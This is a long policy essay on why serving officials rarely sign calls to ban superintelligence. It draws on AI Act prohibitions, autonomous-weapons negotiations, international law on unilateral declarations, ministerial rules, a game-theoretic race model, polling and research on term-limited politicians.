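Trump objected to international control of any kind, so a softer draft probably would not have persuaded him. His objection went further than some in the industry wanted, since several American AI executives had recently called for a coordinated slowdown. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still took part in the Paris meeting in November, though the United States did not sign.

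China's absence is harder to interpret, because its published position has much in common with the September call. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government said that AI should remain under human control and called for testing according to the level of risk. It also insisted on every country's equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups that obstruct others. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, and China offered to host its headquarters in Shanghai. Neither the initiative nor Li's proposal included a call for a ban on superintelligence. China did not sign the Paris declaration of November 2026 either.

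China has signed other declarations. In February 2025 it was among about 60 countries that endorsed the statement from an earlier Paris summit, which called for inclusive, sustainable, safe and trustworthy AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government said the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. So a refusal does not by itself show that a government wants less regulation.

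The governments that refuse to sign also change from one declaration to the next. In November 2023, the United States and China had both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain did not join the September call, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that same week that he wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". It had joined the Paris declaration by 10 November, before Burnham's statement on AI of 30 November.

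### Bans on uses of AI that governments accept

The European Union has the firmest bans. Article 5 of its AI Act prohibits eight practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, predicting from profiling alone that a person will commit a crime, and indiscriminately scraping facial images to build recognition databases. The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, a company that breaks them has risked a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

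The governments that negotiated the Act exempted several uses that they might want for themselves. The Act forbids selling the listed systems, putting them into service or using them, but it does not cover research and development before a system reaches the market, or systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It generally bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, but member states can permit this for certain purposes, such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack.

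UNESCO's recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, which its member states adopted in November 2021, has wider membership and much less force. Under the same text, people should as a rule not cede life-and-death decisions to AI. A recommendation creates no legal duty. China, which runs an enormous network of surveillance cameras, adopted the text with the others. (The United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.)

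Some governments have also signed a treaty that mentions bans, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. It requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain *uses* of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it does not require any party to adopt one.

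In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden had about two months left in office but still represented the United States. Britain, France and the United States had jointly made a similar commitment in 2022. The Biden-Xi understanding is not backed by a treaty or verification. It was probably easy to reach because neither government is known to have wanted to let a machine make the decision.

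### The push for a treaty on autonomous weapons

Serving ministers sound most like the former officials on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human giving the final order. At the New York forum in September 2026, Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said that the time for discussion was over. Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) also quotes Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, who asked for effective rules to preserve human control. Santos, the former Colombian president, spoke at the same event, which The Elders and the institute co-sponsored with six governments. The former president, the serving ministers and a campaign group behind one of the prohibition statements all supported a binding treaty.

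The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before the convention's review conference in Geneva, planned for 16 to 20 November 2026, a coalition of 50 states led by Ireland proposed a timetable. An expert group would negotiate for 25 days over three sessions in 2027 and then report a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarised the Guardian's reporting. France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico backed the proposal, but Britain did not. Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed to a timetable for a binding instrument.

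Support grew during the conference. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the week. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) lists seven countries that pushed for negotiating a treaty within one year: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama.

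*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had the option of replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Early on Saturday, the majority dropped its demand for a protocol and offered "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., a draft proposed to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate", and both had been removed by 3:30 a.m. The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

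The parties will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed a "significant step forward", while campaigners called the result the lowest common denominator (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ministry has a point, because the states now have a mandate to draft something. But the mandate doesn't commit them to a ban, and each opponent keeps its veto.

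Russia's objections decided the final wording, but the United States had also opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. It largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls in line with international humanitarian law. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. When the same convention failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, a group of states negotiated a ban outside it, which they signed in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China.

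### What the accepted bans have in common

Three features might separate the bans that governments accept from those they refuse: whether the ban covers use or development, whether the technology exists yet, and who would lose from the ban.

| Case | What the ban would cover | Technology | Who would lose | Governments' response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social scoring in the EU | Sale and use | Existing | Few European firms or agencies | Binding ban |
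| Live facial recognition by EU police | Use | Existing | Police forces | Binding ban with exceptions |
| Mass surveillance, under UNESCO | Use | Existing | States that practise it | Accepted without legal duties |
| AI decisions to use nuclear weapons | Use | Partly future | No state known to want it | US-China understanding, no treaty |
| Autonomous weapons | Mainly use | Existing | States that build them | About 100 in favour; the US and Russia opposed |
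| Superintelligence | Development | Future | Leading developers and their home states | No known signature by a serving national minister or leader |

Whether the technology already exists is the weakest explanation for governments' reluctance to sign a ban. Autonomous weapons are already on the battlefield, and governments still can't agree to ban them. Governments have also sometimes acted early. In 1995, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where autonomous weapons are also discussed, banned blinding lasers before any army had fielded them widely. A future technology is harder to define, though, and that may matter more than when it arrives.

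The distinction between use and development fits every row, but only one row concerns development, so the table can't show whether that distinction or something else about superintelligence is what matters. Some other cases are better evidence. The EU deliberately exempted research done before a product reaches the market. The 1995 protocol forbids the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their development. In 2018 China told the autonomous weapons talks that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. When governments have a choice, they seem to prefer to forbid use and allow research.

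They don't always insist on it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans development, production and stockpiling, and both superpowers joined. The United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, so the treaty required it to give up little that it still wanted. (The Soviet Union joined and secretly kept its programme, which the absence of inspections made much easier.)

The best overall explanation is who would lose from a prohibition, and it also accounts for details within the cases. The EU's governments exempted their armed forces and made exceptions for their police. UNESCO's members accepted a ban on mass surveillance that none of them had to obey. The split in Geneva was roughly between states that rely on advanced weapons and states that don't, though France, Germany and Italy backed the Irish proposal despite their large arms industries.

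This explanation doesn't easily account for the countries that signed the September call. The leading frontier developers are American and Chinese, so Ireland, Finland and Kenya would lose no leading laboratory to a ban on superintelligence. If harm to their own AI industries were the only deterrent, these governments could have asked for a ban with as little to lose as many states have when they ask for a weapons treaty, but they asked for testing instead. Perhaps their leaders don't believe a ban is necessary, or perhaps they fear other losses, such as access to American models or good relations with Washington.

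Ireland led the coalition for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, but its Taoiseach endorsed nothing stronger than tests and a possible institution for frontier AI. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, so Irish diplomats already had a forum, agreed text and dozens of allies when they made their proposal. A minister who wanted to ban superintelligence would have to start without any of these.

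## What a signature commits a serving official to, and what a ban would cost

When Mary Robinson signed the Statement on Superintelligence, Ireland's policy on AI did not change. If Micheál Martin had signed it, other governments would have asked whether Ireland now wanted a ban, and his officials would have had to prepare one or explain why they weren't. Part of this difference comes from the legal and political rules that apply to people in office. The rest comes from what a government would have to give up to carry out a ban.

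### When a leader's words bind the state

Under article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can conclude a treaty for their state by virtue of their office, without producing a document that authorises them. An open letter is not a treaty, but international judges apply much the same rule to promises a state makes on its own.

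The leading case concerned French nuclear tests in the Pacific (International Court of Justice, 1974). Australia asked the Court to order France to stop testing in the atmosphere, and while the case was under way French leaders began to say they would stop anyway. On 8 June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. Australia's attorney-general told the Court that this was not "a firm, explicit and binding undertaking". France also hedged in a note to New Zealand, writing that the summer's tests would be the last of their type "in the normal course of events".

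The later statements were firmer. In July the French president said at a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the defence minister said twice at a press conference that there would be none in 1975, and he acknowledged leaving out the earlier qualification.

The Court held that France had bound itself. A leader's public declaration, spoken or written, creates a legal duty if the state intends it to, and no other state has to accept the declaration or give anything in return. The Court decided New Zealand's parallel claim, *Nuclear Tests Case (New Zealand v. France)* (1974), on the same ground that day.

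But judges read such promises narrowly when they limit a state's freedom. In 1995 France resumed testing underground, and New Zealand tried to reopen its case. The Court refused, because its 1974 judgment had dealt only with tests in the atmosphere.

The International Law Commission (2006), a UN body of legal experts, later drew ten principles from this and other cases. Under these principles, the same three office-holders can bind their state by declaration, and a state may authorise others to do so within their own field. A minister for AI such as Canada's Evan Solomon might therefore be able to commit his country on AI. A declaration creates duties only if its terms are "clear and specific", and a state can't arbitrarily revoke a binding declaration.

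An official's commitment can be treated as valid internationally even when it is void under domestic law. In 1952 Colombia's foreign minister sent Venezuela a note about Venezuelan sovereignty over the Los Monjes islands. The note turned out to be void under Colombian law because he had no authority to make the commitment. The Commission observed that Colombia had still never disputed the note's validity internationally.

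By these principles, a prime minister who signed the Statement on Superintelligence would almost certainly take on no legal duty. "We call for a prohibition" expresses a view of what should be done without promising that the signatory's own state will do anything. The Global Call for AI Red Lines similarly urges governments to reach an agreement, and ControlAI's Canadian text asks Canada to negotiate one. It would be different if a Taoiseach publicly said "Ireland will not allow anyone to develop superintelligence on its territory" and meant it as a commitment. A later government that wanted to drop that commitment would have to consider how far other states had relied on it and whether circumstances had fundamentally changed.

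So fear of a court is a poor explanation for the missing signatures. The leaders who joined the September 2026 call declared that AI must stay under human control, and none of them seems to have worried that a judge would enforce it. The law matters more as a sign of how others interpret a leader's statements. Diplomats presume that heads of government speak for the state, so it is hard for them to sign anything as private people.

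Even a head of state with little power may not be free to speak publicly. Under Ireland's constitution, the president needs the government's approval to address the nation on a matter of public importance. In 1991 the government refused to let Mary Robinson, then president, give the BBC's Dimbleby lecture. By 2025 she was out of office and no longer needed the government's approval to sign a public statement.

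### Rules for ministers, civil servants and officers

For officials below the top, domestic rules matter more than international law. British ministers work under collective responsibility, the rule that they publicly support the government's agreed position or resign. Under the October 2025 edition of the Cabinet Office's *Ministerial Code*, ministers may argue freely in private but must maintain "a united front" after a decision. Decisions by the cabinet or its committees bind every member of the government, including junior ministers who had no part in them. (The Cabinet Office last updated the Code on 29 June 2026.)

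Under the Code, ministers should also avoid becoming associated with outside organisations whose objectives "may in any degree conflict with government policy", and should not normally offer support to pressure groups. A minister who signed ControlAI's statement would probably breach this guidance even if the cabinet had never discussed superintelligence.

Some backbenchers are under similar pressure. Parliamentary private secretaries, the MPs who assist ministers, are not part of the government but lose the position if they vote against it. The Code also asks them to "exercise discretion" in what they say outside parliament.

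A prime minister can lift collective responsibility for a particular question and still restrict what ministers say about it in public. In *Assisted Dying*, a minute to all ministers, Burnham (2026) let them vote as they wished on a bill to permit assisted dying but asked them to "avoid being part of the public debate", on social media as well as in broadcasts and newspapers. If asked, they could stand by views they had already stated. Under the same terms, ministers could vote freely on a superintelligence bill but would still be expected not to add their names to a campaign's list of supporters. Burnham called the arrangement exceptional and said that collective responsibility would still apply to all other government business.

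A minister who breaks the rule can lose their job, and the prime minister alone decides whether they do. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives Anneliese Dodds as an example of a minister who left rather than defend an agreed policy. She resigned as development minister in February 2025 in protest at cuts to the aid budget.

The Institute for Government also explains that collective responsibility does not apply in Northern Ireland, partly because unionist and nationalist parties have to govern there together. Naomi Long, Northern Ireland's serving justice minister, is on ControlAI's British list, but she is less of an exception than she first appears because the rule that constrains ministers in London does not apply to her.

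Civil servants have their own restrictions. The Civil Service Management Code bars senior British officials from speaking publicly or writing to newspapers about matters of national political controversy. In the United States, ethics rules in the Code of Federal Regulations bar executive branch employees from using their position in a way that could reasonably suggest the government endorses their personal activities or someone else's. In one of the rules' examples, an assistant attorney general may not use the official title to recommend a crime novel on its jacket.

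The regulations don't forbid employees to hold or express opinions. An Environmental Protection Agency analyst may list the job on a personal social media account and post there about recycling, but may not put the agency's seal on the page and imply that the agency approves of the posts. The Department of Defense also lets serving members of the armed forces sign a petition for specific legislation as private citizens, provided they do not act as representatives of the armed forces.

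An American official could therefore probably sign the Statement on Superintelligence by name alone, but that would be of little use to the organisers, who want the office beside the name. Mike Mullen can appear as a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff because he has retired. Jon Wolfsthal's entry gives his old National Security Council post without the word "former", which would have been a problem if he had still held the post. These title rules do not apply to the president or vice-president, so they can't explain why no president has signed.

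Most of these constraints do not apply to legislators outside government. They do not represent the state under article 7, the British code binds them only if they assist a minister, and the American regulations cover only the executive branch. Their party can punish them for a vote, but it has less reason to care about a signature on a non-profit's website, particularly if it has no fixed view on what the signatories are asking for. ControlAI could therefore recruit more than a hundred British parliamentarians without any of them having to give up a job.

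None of these rules explains why a cabinet doesn't back a ban. Collective responsibility can stop a minister from dissenting, but if the prime minister and cabinet wanted a ban, the same rule would oblige every minister to support it.

### What a government would have to pay

A backbencher who signs has nothing more to do, but a government would have to turn the statement into law, starting with the definition. "AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all intellectual tasks" describes a finished system, whereas a company needs to know whether it may train a system before it starts, so legislators would need a criterion they can measure in advance. For a related purpose, the EU's AI Act uses computing power, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. If a ban used this limit, the government would have to keep lowering it,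 because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing. Each reduction would also ban more systems that nobody wanted to ban.

Verification is even harder. Nuclear inspectors can weigh and seal uranium, but a data centre can use the same chips to train a forbidden model one week and run a permitted one the next. Inspectors would have to learn what the chips are doing without learning a company's trade secrets or a government's military secrets. A state that proposed a ban would have to accept such inspections at home and help pay for them abroad.

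Signing early may also weaken a government's bargaining position. Suppose Britain would accept a ban in return for guaranteed access to the best permitted American models. If its prime minister has already called for the ban, Washington has less reason to offer anything. The economist Thomas Schelling argued nearly the opposite in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), that a negotiator can force the other side to give way by publicly giving up the freedom to compromise. But this works only for someone the other side needs, so China could use it in talks on an AI treaty but Portugal probably could not.

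A more immediate risk is friction with Washington. At the UN in September 2026, Donald Trump rejected global efforts to control AI, as Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence?* (2026) reported. New Zealand's experience in the 1980s gives some idea of what a small ally risks. After its government barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports, the United States suspended its security obligations to New Zealand in 1986. It did not impose trade sanctions, and New Zealand kept the ban. In December 2025, the United States reportedly suspended a technology agreement with Britain, three months after signing it, over disputes that included food standards and a tax on digital companies. A government that depends on American technology might expect worse if it called for a ban on what American companies are trying to build.

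Investment is at risk even in countries with no frontier developer. A ban on superintelligence would not forbid data centres or research offices. But a company planning a large data centre wants to know what it may run there in five years, and it may choose a neighbouring country rather than wait for a court to interpret "nearly all intellectual tasks". Ireland is especially exposed, because about half of its corporation tax comes from ten companies, most of them American multinationals.

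The cost that governments with leading developers worry about most is giving up superintelligence and then watching someone else build it.

### The race as a payoff table

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both score 0. If one builds it first and keeps control, that state scores 50 and the other scores -50. If the builders lose control, both states score -100. A state that builds alone can take its time and has a 10% chance of losing control. If both race, they take fewer precautions, so the chance rises to 20%, and each is equally likely to win. These numbers are invented to show the structure of the problem.

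If one state builds alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, and the other state's is −0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = −55. If both race, their chances of winning and losing cancel out, so each has an expected score of −0.2 × 100 = −20. The table lists A's score first.

| | B refrains | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −55, 35 |
| **A builds** | 35, −55 | −20, −20 |

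A does better by building whether B refrains (35 against 0) or builds (−20 against −55). The same is true for B, so both build and end up with −20, although both would have preferred 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A government that simply promised to refrain would be choosing the top row, where it gets −55 if the other government builds.

The result depends heavily on the 10% risk. Building alone has a negative expected value once the chance of losing control, *p*, passes one third, because the expected gain of 50 × (1 − *p*) is smaller than the expected loss of 100 × *p*. The next table repeats the calculation for higher risks, still assuming that a race adds ten percentage points.

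| Risk when one state builds alone | Building alone | Refraining while the other builds | Both build | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35 | −55 | −20 | Build whatever the other does |
| 40% | −10 | −70 | −50 | Do the same as the other |
| 85% | −77.5 | −92.5 | −95 | Refrain whatever the other does |

At 40%, neither state would want to build if it trusted the other to refrain, so a ban would largely enforce itself once both had that trust. At 10%, each state would be tempted to cheat. Much of the disagreement over whether a ban is realistic or naive may result from different estimates of this figure, on which AI researchers disagree widely.

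### A pledge that depends on others joining

A state can make a conditional pledge to refrain from building as long as the other state refrains, and to build if the other builds. In the earlier case with a 10% risk, if both states pledge, both refrain and score 0. If A pledges and B builds anyway, A builds too and both get −20. A avoids the −55 that made refraining so dangerous, and does no worse than if it had never pledged. B now gets −20 by building and 0 by pledging, so it should pledge as well.

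It works only if A detects B's secret programme early enough to respond. Let *d* be the chance of that. B's expected payoff from cheating is then 35 × (1 − *d*) − 20 × *d*, which is positive whenever *d* is below about 64%. If the risk of building alone were 20% instead of 10%, inspectors would need to catch cheating in time only 40% of the time. Verification can therefore be less reliable when both governments believe the technology is more dangerous.

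ControlAI's Canadian text comes closest to such a pledge, because it asks for an international "trust but verify" regime. The Statement on Superintelligence sets conditions for lifting the ban, but none depends on who else joins. A cautious government could add one by pledging to prohibit superintelligence on its territory once the United States and China have done so under inspection. That would avoid the −55, but the prohibition might never take effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and three decades later it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

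The table leaves out most countries, such as Ireland, which is neither A nor B. If A and B race, Ireland can't win, and it suffers with everyone else if they lose control. It would give up almost nothing by promising not to build superintelligence, because it wasn't going to build any. Fear of falling behind can therefore explain American and Chinese reluctance much better than Irish reluctance, unless Ireland expects to share in an American victory.

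### A rule for predicting who signs

A simple rule puts these costs together. A person signs if

*agreement + reputational gain > cost of office*

Agreement is how much the person values the policy proposed in the text. Reputational gain includes approval from voters, colleagues and the press. The cost of office covers everything described above, from the risk of dismissal to trouble with Washington. To apply the rule, assume that everyone scores 4 on agreement and 2 on reputational gain, so a person signs whenever the cost is below 6. The costs in the table are guesses, and only their order matters.

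| Office | Assumed cost | Prediction | Published signatures on a ban or red lines call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Former official | 1 | Signs | Most of the political signatories |
| Legislator outside government | 3 | Signs | Several on each call, and twelve by name in Canada |
| Leader of a small state with no frontier developer | 5 | Signs | None known |
| Minister whose cabinet opposes a ban | 9 | Does not sign | None known |
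| Leader of a state with a leading developer | 10 | Does not sign | None known |

The rule roughly predicts how former officials, legislators and ministers rank in likelihood of signing, but so would several other explanations. It also fits the history of milder texts, which commit a signatory to less. Audrey Tang signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk as a serving minister in 2023, and leaders of 20 countries have signed the September call.

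When signing has few consequences for them, people can also sign a text that only roughly matches their views. In the press release, which Hardin published, Wolfsthal said that such a technology "must not be unleashed" until its developers know it cannot escape human control. That is closer to a condition for releasing the technology than to a ban on developing it. Mark Beall, another former American security official, warned in the same press release about superintelligence "without proper safeguards". A government that signed the same sentence would have to decide which of these readings was its policy.

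The rule fails most clearly for small states, where no leader is known to have signed either call. The assumed cost of 5 may be too low for them, since Ireland depends on American companies, and Finland and Norway depend on an American-led alliance for their defence. But if we raised the cost whenever a prediction failed, the rule would fit any outcome and be useless for prediction.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons helps test whether American disapproval is the main obstacle to a superintelligence ban. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the treaty against the wishes of every nuclear power, and more than 90 have signed. Ireland, Austria and New Zealand joined. Norway, as a NATO member, stayed out, and so has Finland. Alliance with the United States seems to matter a great deal, but many small states outside the alliance were willing to annoy Washington over a ban that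 didn't require them to give up any weapons. If American disapproval were the main obstacle to a superintelligence ban, Ireland and Austria should have been among the first to call for one.

The rule leaves out whether anyone asked the government to sign and whether its signature would change anything. The nuclear treaty came with a conference, a draft and a date for signature, while the Red Lines organisers were still looking for a government willing to propose a resolution. A small state's leader may agree strongly that superintelligence is dangerous and still see no point in risking even a little goodwill on a non-profit's statement that neither the US nor the Chinese government will read. The rule should multiply the agreement term by the signature's expected effect, which may be close to zero for a small state acting alone.

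If small states hold back because they would be alone, we should expect several to sign together once one proposes a text and the others can see who else is joining. If a friendly government made a serious proposal and none of them joined, that would be much better evidence that the leaders of these states don't want a ban.

### The reasons governments give

American officials have been the most direct. Two days after the Red Lines call launched in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". He objected to who would be in charge, so better wording about superintelligence would not have resolved his objection. JD Vance had made an economic argument at the Paris summit that February, warning that regulation could kill the industry.

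Britain refused to sign the same summit's statement partly because it found the text too vague on global governance. The Statement on Superintelligence would do worse by that standard, since it mentions no institution.

Proponents have a fairly good answer to the economic argument. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute says in Hardin's release that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine, but companies are racing to build systems designed to replace people. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, wants to develop tools that cure diseases "rapidly". A government could act on this distinction and still permit nearly everything its hospitals and businesses use. The answer is weaker for general-purpose models, because training that makes a model better at biology tends to make it better at many other things. Nobody has shown where a developer could stop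 and keep only the medical benefits.

One proposed answer to the American refusal is a coalition of willing states, like the one that banned anti-personnel landmines. The comparison is only partly convincing. Giving up landmines makes a country's own fields safer even if Russia keeps its stockpile, but giving up superintelligence does not protect a country from a system that someone builds in California or Shenzhen. To reduce the danger, a coalition would have to influence states that stay outside.

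The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could together slow both American and Chinese developers by restricting supplies to anyone training superintelligence. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips. But these countries rely heavily on American protection or trade, and they would be restricting some of their most valuable exports. They would therefore lose more by acting than states with less leverage, such as Ireland, which would risk little by signing but would also have little direct effect.

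### What the polls show

Campaigners also argue that a ban is popular. If they are right, signing would do more for an official's reputation. In the Future of Life Institute's American poll, 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, at least for now. Hardin also reports that 73% support robust regulation and only 5% support the "status quo of unregulated development". The release does not reproduce the questions, so readers have to rely on its descriptions of the answers.

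Just over half of the 64% would accept superhuman AI once it was confirmed safe, and they might be content with a strict licensing system that lets developers who pass continue. Max Tegmark said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He appears to have subtracted the 5% who favour unregulated development from 100%, but the remainder includes people who want ordinary regulation and any who had no opinion.

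British figures show a similar pattern. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in January 2025, reported by TIME, 60% of adults favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, while 87% backed a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. Campaign groups paid for both polls and chose what to ask, though that doesn't make the answers false.

Majorities in both countries seem to dislike the idea of superintelligence, so a minister who called for a ban would probably not be defying public opinion. But the milder policy is more popular in both polls and close to what governments have already endorsed. A politician can get most of the approval without the drawbacks of a ban by calling for mandatory testing. The headline figures also don't show how many people would still favour a ban if it meant fewer data centre jobs, or if China carried on developing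 the technology.

### Whether waiting costs more

Governments can also postpone the question, which is the option campaigners attack most directly. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argued that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The reason for haste, according to Hardin's release, is that leading experts expect superintelligence in less than ten years and do not know how they would control it.

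If there is a 10% chance each year that somebody builds superintelligence, a government that waits three years has a 27% chance of acting too late (1 − 0.9³). At 2% a year, the chance is 6%. The government has to weigh that risk against what it would learn by waiting. In three years it might have a usable definition of superintelligence, better inspection methods, or evidence that the danger is smaller than it feared, any of which would make a ban less burdensome or unnecessary.

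The calculation also leaves out that delay would make a ban harder to accept. No state has superintelligence today, so none would have to give it up. If American or Chinese developers come close to building it, their country's armed forces and companies will expect to use it, and giving it up will be much harder for the government.

This is a strong reason to start negotiating early, but a weaker one for a prime minister to sign the statement. Treaties take years, and most of the definitions and inspection methods would have to be worked out during the talks. But a government could open talks on a conditional ban without signing a campaign group's statement, and it would then have some say over the definition, the inspectors and which states must join before the ban takes effect.

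## Whether people say different things once they leave office

Ministers who leave office are no longer bound by collective responsibility, and other governments stop treating their words as those of the state. Former officials may therefore sign these calls because they are finally free to say what they think. But they have also stopped making the decisions and reading the secret briefings, and either change could alter what they say.

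### Four accounts of the change

A former official who calls for a ban may have supported one all along and can now say so. They may have changed their mind because they had time to reflect or learned something new. They may be bolder because somebody else would now have to deal with the lost investment and the quarrel with Washington. Or they may no longer see the intelligence reports and diplomatic messages that kept them cautious.

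The accounts make different predictions about the same person.

| Account | Private advice while in office | When the public position changes | If the person returns to office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free to speak | Same view as after leaving | Soon after leaving | Goes quiet, but gives the same private advice |
| Changed their mind | A different view | Whenever the new facts or thoughts arrive | Keeps the new view |
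| No longer responsible | Milder, with more attention to costs | Soon after leaving | Becomes milder in private too |
| No longer informed | Milder, because of what the secret reports contain | Gradually, as old knowledge goes out of date | Becomes milder after the first briefings |

The private advice officials gave in office is the most useful evidence and the hardest to get. Britain normally keeps cabinet papers closed for 20 years, and a former minister's memory of what they said is a poor substitute.

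The last account also depends on the secrets being reassuring or showing that a ban would not work. If the classified reports on AI are more alarming than the newspapers, former officials should become calmer when they lose access to them.

### Politicians who cannot run again

Politicians who have reached a term limit are a partial substitute for retired ones. They still hold office but no longer have to please voters to keep it, so any preference they were hiding from voters should begin to show.

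Besley and Case (1995), in *Does Electoral Accountability Affect Economic Policy Choices?*, compared American governors who could run again with those who could not, from 1950 to 1986. Taxes and spending responded to a binding term limit under Democratic governors. In the sample as a whole, both were higher under governors serving a final term. In a later paper, Besley and Case extended their data to the mid-1990s and found that the effect had gradually disappeared.

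Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose offered an explanation in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011). Over the period, nearly a third of the states moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit, and a governor in a second term has already been re-elected. Suppose half of all candidates are competent, and a competent governor always succeeds with effort and succeeds 60% of the time without it, while an incompetent one never succeeds. A governor limited to one term has no electoral reason to try, so the chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. A first-term governor who can run again tries, which raises the chance to 50%. If voters re-elect only the governors who succeed, every second-term governor is competent and succeeds 60% of the time without trying.

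In this example, final-term governors stop trying under either limit, yet they look much worse than other governors under a one-term limit and slightly better under a two-term limit. To separate the two effects, Alt and colleagues compared governors serving the same term, some of whom could run again. Growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under the governors who could run again.

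Former presidents who sign open letters have also been through a long selection process, so comparing them with serving ministers does not separate the effect of leaving office from existing differences between the two groups.

Cleaner evidence comes from Brazil, where mayors do not choose their auditors. The federal government picks towns by public lottery and sends a team to check how the mayor spent federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the reports on 476 municipalities, 270 with a first-term mayor and 206 with a second-term mayor, who could not run again immediately. Corruption accounted for 5.5% of the audited money under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. After adjusting for differences between the towns and mayors, they estimated that mayors who could be re-elected stole 27% less. The result held when they compared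 towns where the previous mayor had narrowly won or narrowly lost, and when they limited the first-term group to mayors who later won a second term.

The prospect of another term does restrain politicians, but it had kept the mayors in this study from stealing rather than from voicing principled opinions. First and second terms also differed little in towns with local media or a public prosecutor, which suggests that other scrutiny can replace some of the discipline of an election.

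### How departing legislators vote and speak

A legislative vote is more like a signature than a tax rate or a stolen school budget is, because voting and signing both put a politician's name to a policy. If politicians spend their careers hiding their real views from voters, their votes should change once they decide to retire.

Officials mostly don't say different things once they leave office. *Out of Office, Out of Step?* (Schönenberger 2024) reviewed the research on the US Congress and found that members' votes typically stay the same after they announce their retirement, although Alt and colleagues list several studies in which members voted more sincerely in their last term. One of these, *Representation, Voluntary Retirement, and Shirking in the Last Term* (Tien 2001), used interest-group ratings that others had adjusted to make them comparable over time, and concluded that voluntary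 retirees moved away from their voters' views. Researchers have also disagreed about how to compare voting scores between Congresses and whether to treat all departing members as one group. Crespin, Carson and Jenkins called that grouping theoretically questionable. If the answer depends on choices like these, the average effect is probably small.

The fact that retiring members' votes change little doesn't prove that they were always sincere. Voters may have already removed members who disagreed with them, or members may have stopped voting to please their constituents months before they announced their retirement.

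Schönenberger avoided both problems. After a November election, the old House of Representatives keeps sitting until January, so members who have just lost vote on the same bills as colleagues who have just won. He compared narrow losers with narrow winners from the same party, and measured how far each had moved since before the election. The losers moved towards their party's extreme by 0.1 on a scale from −1 (very liberal) to +1 (very conservative). That is about as far as the average member stands from the middle of their own party, and about 17% of the distance between a narrowly defeated member and the opponent who replaced them. The shift was larger for members whose seats had been at greater risk, as we would expect if fear of voters had been moderating them.

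The losers also missed more votes, by 4.5 percentage points, but this did not explain the shift. They followed their party's instructions as often as before.

Evidence from state politics gives less support to the idea that people say different things once they leave office. Schönenberger notes that state legislators who reach a term limit do less work, but their votes show no ideological change. Matsusaka (2025) examined 4,192 votes on 33 laws in ten states and found that legislators voted with the majority opinion in their district 66% of the time. Term limits had no reliable connection to how often they did so, and the legislators' own ideology explained most of the votes.

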